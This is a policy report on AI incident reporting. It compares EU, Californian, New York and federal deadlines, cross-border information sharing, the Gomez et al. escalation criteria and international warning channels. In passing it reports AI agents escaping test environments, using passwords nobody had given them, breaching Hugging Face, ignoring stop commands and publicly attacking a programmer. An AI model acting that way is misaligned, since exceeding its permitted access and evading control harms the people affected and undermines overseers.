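The EU's later deadlines depend partly on when the developer resolves the incident. Under the code, an incident is resolved once the developer has adopted measures to rectify the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. A developer that needed until July to do this would have to send updates through the spring and early summer, and its final report would be due by September at the latest.

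The developer could save work by writing one document by 4 March. It would contain the first seven items of the EU's code, the explanation California requires of why the event qualifies, and a line on internal use. The code allows companies to report what they know and record what is missing, so the developer could file early. It could send the same document to New York, Brussels and California that day, but all three would receive the mistaken theory about the sensor. The developer would then have to send each a correction and track which version each had.

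### Legal routes to a single filing

#### Equivalence clauses in the American states

Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, and if it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal standard instead. The developer complies with California's incident-reporting rules as long as it meets that standard, and breaks California law if it doesn't.

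The clause covers guidance as well as binding rules, so the voluntary guidance that three federal agencies issued in October 2026 is a type of document that California could consider. But the guidance sets no reporting deadline in days, so California could hardly treat it as equivalent to a 15-day limit.

If Congress passed Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a report under it could replace a developer's filing in California, because the bill's seven-day limit is strict enough for that state. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours, so they would have good reason to reject the bill as too slow under their own clauses, and developers could still have to file there separately.

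California could also lose information by using its clause. The federal rule doesn't have to require reporting to the state, so the Office of Emergency Services might learn of an incident only if the federal government told it. Because the clause covers only federal rules, a report to the EU's AI Office can't qualify, even if it contains far more than California requires.

#### Federal pre-emption

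Congress could also reduce the number of filings by overriding state laws with a federal one. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a national AI framework to override conflicting state laws and created a Justice Department team to challenge such laws in court. Calling for a framework in an executive order doesn't override state law, and SB 53 remains in force.

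If Congress replaced the state laws with a federal reporting duty, a developer might have one American report to file instead of three. If it overrode them without creating a federal duty, the developer would have no American report to file. An equivalence clause avoids that outcome because the state keeps its own rule until the state finds a federal rule that is at least as strict.

#### The EU's single entry point

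The European Commission has proposed a single entry point for incident reports as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. In the presentation *Digital Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), Commission officials told member states that a company may have to report the same event to different authorities in several countries, using different forms. They warned that this may discourage reporting.

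Under the proposal, a company would submit one notification through a portal run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Digital Omnibus package*, a note by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists the laws the portal would cover: the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, the GDPR, DORA for financial firms, and EU rules on electronic identity and on the resilience of critical organisations. Aviation and electricity could be added later. According to Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting*, companies could add to a notification after submitting it, and the portal would open at least 18 months after the law is approved.

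The portal doesn't cover AI incidents. *Regulatory Simplification*, a post by the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica, describes AI reporting as "not yet included". If an AI agent stole personal data from a hospital, the hospital could use the portal for its data-breach notice, but the model's developer would have to report separately to the AI Office.

Even for the laws it covers, the portal would not make reporting requirements uniform. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that NIS2 would keep its own triggers, required content and deadlines, and that the portal would forward each report to the competent national body. *Digital fitness check*, a German industry paper, calls the entry point a helpful first step but says the laws behind it should converge as well.

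The member states have since backed away from a single European portal. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position, which they agreed on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that they instead want one entry point in each country, an EU-level information point and clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents. A company that operates in one country might notice little difference, but one with an incident in five countries could have to use more than one portal.

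The new EU data rules are not yet final. Talks with the European Parliament will begin once its members have agreed on a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

### What cybersecurity and finance have tried

#### One portal for product security

The EU already runs a single portal for reports under one law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers connected devices and software. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how the portal works.

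The manufacturer files one notification and chooses the national cyber incident team that will receive it, generally the one in the country where it makes its main security decisions. That team forwards the notification to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold. ENISA normally gets a copy at the same time, though in exceptional circumstances it initially receives only part of the information.

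The portal solves the problem of telling many countries about one event, which is much of what a multinational AI incident would require. But it works because all the recipients apply the same law with the same deadlines. A manufacturer that picks the wrong national team may also have to file again, and companies have to type reports into a web page because the first version can't connect to their own software. The portal won't accept voluntary reports of near misses until a later phase.

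#### A common format for banks

Financial regulators have tried to agree on what information incident reports should contain without making their reporting laws the same. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities from the largest economies, completed its Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) in April 2025. FIRE covers operational incidents at financial firms, including cyberattacks.

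FIRE standardises the items in a report and their meanings. The items cover who is reporting, what happened, how badly it affected the firm and others, and what the firm had learned by the time it closed the incident. A firm can start with a few items and add more in later reports. The Board also produced a machine-readable version, so one authority's computers can read a report that a firm prepared for another.

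Each authority still decides which incidents firms must report, how soon, and which parts of FIRE to use, if any. A bank with an incident affecting both London and Singapore may therefore have to meet two regulators' deadlines and requirements, but if both regulators use FIRE, it can draw both reports from the same data.

It is too early to know how much the common format will help. British regulators took the draft format into account when they proposed new incident-reporting rules in December 2024. They were writing rules anyway, so fitting them to the format took relatively little extra work. An authority with a working form and years of old data has less reason to switch, but most AI reporting schemes are too new to have much old data.

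FIRE was also easier to design than the OECD's framework because it is for regulated firms, which know their own systems and report to authorities that have worked together for years. The OECD's framework has to suit users as different as a bank, a regulator and a teenager deceived by a deepfake, which helps explain why so many of its useful fields are optional.

### Should the rules converge?

Companies mainly want convergence because it would save work. The technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE argues in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) that mismatched deadlines force companies to send premature updates when they should be fixing the incident. It wants the single entry point to cover the AI Act and to use one form based on international standards.

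Convergence would reduce the work of reporting AI incidents, but the benefit is easy to exaggerate. In the warehouse example, the developer has to make four filings in 15 days, and two of them can be very short. The hard part is finding out what the model did, which the developer would have to do even if it reported to only one authority. Convergence would help more with incidents that also involve stolen data or damaged networks, because several older laws then apply as well.

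Comparable data would be a bigger gain. Suppose officials wanted to know how many incidents in 2027 involved an agent that ignored a command to stop. None of the forms has a box for this, so someone would have to read every report and decide what each company meant by phrases such as "unexpected behaviour". If every form had the same field for it, officials could get a first count in minutes.

#### Reasons to keep some differences

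Authorities need different information from a report. The emergency services in Ghent need to know where the danger is and how to turn the agent off. The AI Office needs the root cause to judge whether the company managed its risks properly. Completing a form detailed enough for the AI Office would delay the warning to the emergency services, but a form short enough to send quickly would give the AI Office very little information.

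Differences between rules also let governments learn which ones work. California and New York use nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident but have very different deadlines. After a few years, researchers could compare the reports and see whether New York's arrive early enough to prevent harm or are mostly wrong. Kesari's study of data-breach laws was possible because American states had different rules.

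The strongest objection to aligning the rules is that they may all end up as weak as the weakest one. DIGITALEUROPE wants the main deadline to be 72 hours, counted only from when a company confirms an incident. This would reduce false alarms but give companies that investigate slowly more time to report. New York and Illinois avoid that problem because a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough to start the clock. The EU's member states also want to simplify reporting, and their position includes a longer deadline for reporting data breaches, according to the Society for Computers & Law.

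These objections apply mostly to shared triggers and deadlines. California wouldn't weaken its law by recording a model's version in the same way as the AI Office, and New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. It therefore looks worthwhile for governments to agree on which facts a report should include, even if they never agree on when a company must report them.

A common form can still go out of date. The OECD chose its 29 criteria before the breakouts of 2026, and none of the criteria records whether an agent left its test environment or used a password nobody had given it. Authorities would need to be able to add such fields without waiting for every other country to agree.

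## How can authorities share incident information across borders?

EU authorities can share AI incident reports with one another, and they can send confidential details to a foreign regulator if an agreement between the two sides protects the details' confidentiality. California's SB 53 lists who may receive a report from the state, and the list includes no foreign governments. In the autumn of 2026, governments promised new channels for sharing news of AI incidents through the G7, between the United States and China, and at a meeting in Paris. There is no public sign that any of these channels has been used to send a warning yet.

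### What the law lets an authority pass on

Article 78 of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and investigations when they handle information obtained under the Act. The rule covers reports from developers of the most capable models and reports on high-risk systems. Authorities may ask only for data they strictly need and must delete it once they no longer need it.

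Under Article 78, these duties don't stop authorities from exchanging information and issuing warnings across borders within the EU. If a national authority finds that a high-risk system is also breaking the rules in other member states, it must tell those countries. When police, border or asylum authorities use the AI and disclosing information about it could endanger security, an authority must first consult the deployer and the authority that supplied the information.

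The Commission and member states may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced such an arrangement for AI incidents. Sharing any personal data in a report must also comply with the GDPR's rules on transfers abroad.

In the hospital example, the AI Office would need an arrangement with Japan before it could send Japanese officials the developer's confidential report on the faulty ordering agent. Without one, it could probably still warn them that hospitals should stop using a particular version of the agent, because that warning needn't contain trade secrets.

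SB 53 lists who California may send incident reports to, and foreign governments aren't on the list. The law doesn't expressly forbid sending a report abroad, but a cautious official would treat the list as complete. The federal government is on it, and SB 53 sets no conditions on what a federal agency does with a report, so the agency could still pass it to the EU. California's annual summaries won't be much help to other countries in an emergency, because they combine a year of incidents and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

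Neither law stops a developer from sending its own report to a foreign government. This is the simplest route today, but the developer has to want to use it and know whom to contact. OpenAI sent its warning about Australia's Medicare portal to a general public inbox.

### Why companies and governments hold back

A company that sends a candid report abroad may find it used against the company in a foreign lawsuit. Competitors could learn from it how the company builds its models, and attackers could use it to exploit an unfixed flaw. Governments also have a reason to withhold information, because intelligence agencies usually share material on condition that the recipient doesn't pass it on without permission. An agency that learned of an incident this way might not be able to tell an ally that it had happened.

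#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use a report against the person or company that made it, if they meet certain conditions. The American aviation regulator, for example, waives the penalty for a pilot's mistake if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, the mistake was unintentional and involved no crime or accident, and the pilot has had no violation in the previous five years. Zaheed Kara of GovAI wants regulators to try something similar for AI developers that report early.

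Conditions like those for pilots partly answer the common objection that a safe harbour protects careless companies. A safe harbour binds only the jurisdiction that grants it, which is a harder problem for sharing across borders. California could promise not to fine a developer over a report, but a Belgian court could still use the same report as evidence. Each jurisdiction that receives reports would have to extend similar protection to reports from abroad, which would probably require new laws.

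#### Anonymised summaries

An authority can publish what it has learned from an incident with the names removed. This works well in aviation because there are so many pilots, but only a few companies train frontier models. A summary that mentions agents escaping through a package server would identify OpenAI to anyone who follows the news. Removing enough detail to hide the developer would also remove the model's name and version, which a foreign hospital needs to tell whether it is at risk.

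#### Tiered access

Cybersecurity teams already label information by how widely it may be shared. Under their Traffic Light Protocol, red information is only for the people in the conversation, amber may be shared with those who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients, green may be shared within the wider security community, and clear information is public. Under a similar protocol for AI incidents, every government could receive the warning, technical agencies could receive the logs, and only a handful of engineers could receive details of an unfixed flaw.

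The labels depend on trust, and the sender may not trust the country with the most exposed hospitals. A restricted label can also prevent an official who knows of a danger from telling the people who face it. The sender could avoid this by attaching a short warning that the recipient may publish.

### Which incidents need an international response?

Authorities that are willing to share information still have to decide which incidents to pass on. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) proposed eight criteria for making this decision and tried them on ten incidents. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI regulation, incident databases and the rules of other fields, and kept those that mattered to the decision, had a precedent and seemed workable.

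| Criterion | What assessors ask |
|---|---|
| AI causation | Did AI help cause the incident, and how sure is that? |
| Scope | Does existing law exclude this area, such as military use? |
| Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone copy its weights out, or did its developer lose control? |
| Pattern | Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? |
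| Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it severe (level 4) or catastrophic (level 5)? |
| Spread across borders | Does containing the incident require international coordination? |
| Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a failure that could affect other systems or countries? |

Assessors work through the criteria in order and reach one of three outcomes. They escalate the incident if governments need to coordinate a response, issue an alert if sharing information or offering help is enough, or discard the incident if it needs no international response.

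An incident that meets the immediate-escalation criterion is escalated at once, even if nobody has been harmed. Severe harm that spreads across borders also leads to escalation. Near misses that reveal a wider risk lead to an alert, as do less severe incidents that matter to more than one country. The criteria leave out intent because assessors can rarely establish it early, and a dangerous incident needs a response whether or not it was intentional.

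#### The ten incidents

For each incident, Gomez and colleagues asked whether the framework would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence. They then varied details such as the number of countries affected to see whether the result changed.

| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude for espionage in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
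| Users of xAI's Grok made sexual images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate | Pattern, then severity |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Pattern, then severity |
| Russian military intelligence funded campaigns that spread AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A network linked to Russian military intelligence planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
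| Researchers reached an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | Risk signal without severe harm |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
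| OpenAI allegedly didn't alert authorities to violent chats by a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI didn't cause the shooting |

The framework worked best on sudden, serious events in which AI played a clear part, and less well on harm that builds up from many small cases.

#### Four reasons why rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues trace missed incidents to four patterns in how lawmakers write reporting rules.

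Most rules require reporting only after harm is confirmed. A developer can see from its logs that someone has copied a model's weights, but not what the thief does next. Gomez and colleagues want incidents escalated before harm occurs when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible damage is likely, and no single party can see both the danger and its results.

Rules also tend to assess incidents one at a time, so each fake image may count as moderate harm even when millions of them ruin many lives. DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance, handles this better by requiring banks to add together related incidents with the same root cause.

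Some legal thresholds are hard to test in practice. To apply the AI Act's threshold for breaches of fundamental rights law, a developer would have to list every relevant law and decide what a breach looks like in its own data. California's catastrophe threshold of 50 people or $1 billion is much clearer but excludes much serious harm. DORA is a compromise between the two, with several measurable thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours.

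The last pattern is harm that doesn't occur as a distinct event. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed warning signs such as psychosis or mania. If authorities treated this as a cross-border incident, they would have one every week. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI authorities instead react to an unusual rise, much as banks expect a certain level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. This would require a reliable baseline, but so far developers hold most of the data and use different categories.

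#### Is the study right about SB 53?

Under the definition behind the reporting duty in California's SB 53, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Gomez and colleagues mistakenly include property damage, writing that the theft must lead to "death, bodily injury, or property damage". The error probably comes from their citing section 1107, which belongs to the act's chapter on whistleblowers and has its own definitions.

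The correction strengthens their argument, since incidents must cause even more harm than they thought before reporting is required. But their account of the 50-person threshold makes the rule seem narrower than it is. The threshold applies only to catastrophes, and a single injury is enough to require a report if a developer has lost control of a model.

#### How much the test can show

Gomez and colleagues designed the framework, chose the incidents and judged the results themselves. They had no independent list of incidents that deserved escalation, so the test can show where the criteria are hard to apply but not how often they give the right answer. They acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every kind of risk and that other assessors might have judged them differently. The two Russian cases also overlap, because both draw on the same entry in the AI Incident Database.

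Two of the escalations are hard to reconcile with the framework's rules. Escalation for harm requires level 4, but neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any single category. Gomez and colleagues explain that grouping many small cases let them judge their combined severity. They also concede that the framework has no way to combine several level 3 scores. Another team could have followed the same rules and issued only an alert.

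The result for the coding agent raises a similar doubt. Gomez and colleagues file the incident under loss of control, which is supposed to trigger immediate escalation, yet they gave it an alert. Nobody had identified the agent's operator or model, so it may have been impossible to tell whether a developer had lost control, and officials would often face the same uncertainty.

Gomez and colleagues recommend exercises with assessors from different organisations. The Hugging Face breach, which happened after they finished reviewing the law in April 2026, would make a good case for one. If officials from five countries scored it separately and disagreed, they would know which criteria to rewrite.

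### Channels that exist or that governments have promised

#### The G7

The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October 2026, and France, which held the presidency, issued a chair's statement. Ministers saw a need for a coordinated approach to sharing information on frontier models' risks and incidents involving them, according to 春夏冬 (2026), *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, a Japanese news report based on the government's provisional translation. *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that they also discussed how to ensure rapid reporting of cyberattacks involving advanced AI.

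The G7 already has four groups that might hear about an AI incident, covering digital policy, cybersecurity, financial regulation and foreign affairs. If an AI agent broke into a bank's systems, all four could have an interest, and none would clearly be in charge. G7 ministers considered a high-level group to connect the four groups but only listed it as an option.

They also preferred to build on existing bodies, including the OECD and the Hiroshima reporting framework. A month earlier, Canada's AI minister was talking to his counterparts about a new AI safety organisation, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). The G7's leaders had discussed incident sharing at their June summit, though their texts didn't mention the Hiroshima process, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* points out.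 So far the G7 has produced a shared position on incidents but no procedure for members to report them to one another.

#### The United States and China

After a summit in Washington, the White House announced on 25 September 2026 that the United States and China would set up a communication channel for AI incidents. China's government confirmed this the next day in almost the same words, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The announcement didn't specify a start date, which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

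US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China were still setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that each side would use it to warn the other promptly of serious incidents. Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel is open.

In the broadcaster VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, specialists differ on what the channel would be for. The consultant Paul Triolo suggests it would likely be used when an AI agent enters websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face breach might have qualified under Triolo's description if the company had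 been Chinese, but it probably wouldn't have been serious enough under Chan's.

Triolo also thinks both governments first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. China had such a mandate by July 2025, but gaps in American rules could leave Washington with nothing to pass on when China most needs a warning. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. Each side will worry that describing an accident reveals what its rival's models can do, or what its own can't.

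#### National AI safety institutes

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders agreed to create a network of national AI safety institutes. Its tasks would include monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents" and sharing information about models and their risks, according to digiworld.news' *Global leaders agree to launch international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its best-known joint work has been testing models. It doesn't seem to have set up a way to exchange incident reports.

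The institutes would be sensible recipients because their staff can understand a model's logs and many already work with developers. But most can't order a company to act, so they would have to pass urgent warnings to a regulator or a cyber agency. Agreements between two countries may be quicker to arrange. Canada and the United Kingdom renewed a partnership on AI security in October, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Partnerships like this could include confidentiality terms for incident reports.

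#### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six governments and ten companies signed a voluntary declaration on AI safety. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the signatories promised to strengthen early warnings and notification of serious incidents, including possible losses of control, and to study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. Governments also plan secure channels for whistleblowers.

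The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta had not signed the declaration when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce its commitments. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. The criticism is fair, because the declaration only commits its signatories to study a mechanism. But it brings developers and governments into the same agreement, which the US–China channel doesn't.

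### How health and nuclear authorities warn one another

For decades, governments have had binding duties to warn one another about disease outbreaks and nuclear accidents. The World Health Organization (WHO) runs the system for outbreaks under its International Health Regulations. The Convention on Early Notification, which countries agreed in 1986 through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), covers nuclear accidents.

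| | International Health Regulations | Early Notification Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Who notifies | The country where the event occurs, through a national contact point | The country responsible for the facility or activity |
| Whom | The WHO | The IAEA and countries that the accident may affect |
| Trigger | Any case of smallpox, wild polio, SARS or a new type of human influenza, or another event that meets two of four tests | A radioactive release, actual or likely, that may cross a border and matter for safety in another country |
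| Deadline | 24 hours after assessing the event | Immediately |
| Fine for silence | None | None |

Officials apply four tests to other health events: whether the effects are serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread to other countries, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They skip this assessment for the short list of diseases, where a delay would be most dangerous. Gomez and colleagues modelled their immediate-escalation criterion on that list.

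#### Where countries stayed silent

The health rules did not lead to a prompt official warning of COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China found a public statement about pneumonia cases on the Wuhan health authority's website. The WHO asked the Chinese government for information the next day and received it on 3 January, although the rules require a first reply within 24 hours.

The International Health Regulations let the WHO act on unofficial reports and ask the country concerned to confirm them. No international body has a similar power for AI. When Hugging Face announced in July 2026 that unknown AI agents had attacked it, nobody was responsible for asking each government whether a developer in its country had agents it couldn't account for.

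Countries that report promptly can suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron coronavirus variant in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned travellers from the region. A government that expects others to ban its AI products after a warning has the same reason to delay reporting an incident.

The nuclear convention was a response to the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. The Soviet Union announced the accident two days after the explosion, when a Swedish power station had already detected the radiation. The convention didn't end such silences. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, which French and German scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident at its Mayak nuclear plant there. Radiation levels in Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued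 that the convention didn't require a warning.

Sweden and its neighbours could measure the radiation from Chernobyl themselves, but an AI agent's actions leave traces mainly in its developer's and victim's logs, which are usually privately held. Health and nuclear authorities also tend to hear of emergencies from hospitals and power stations they already supervise, while many governments don't supervise the companies that train frontier models. A treaty that obliged governments to warn one another about AI incidents would therefore achieve little in countries where developers don't have to report them to the government.
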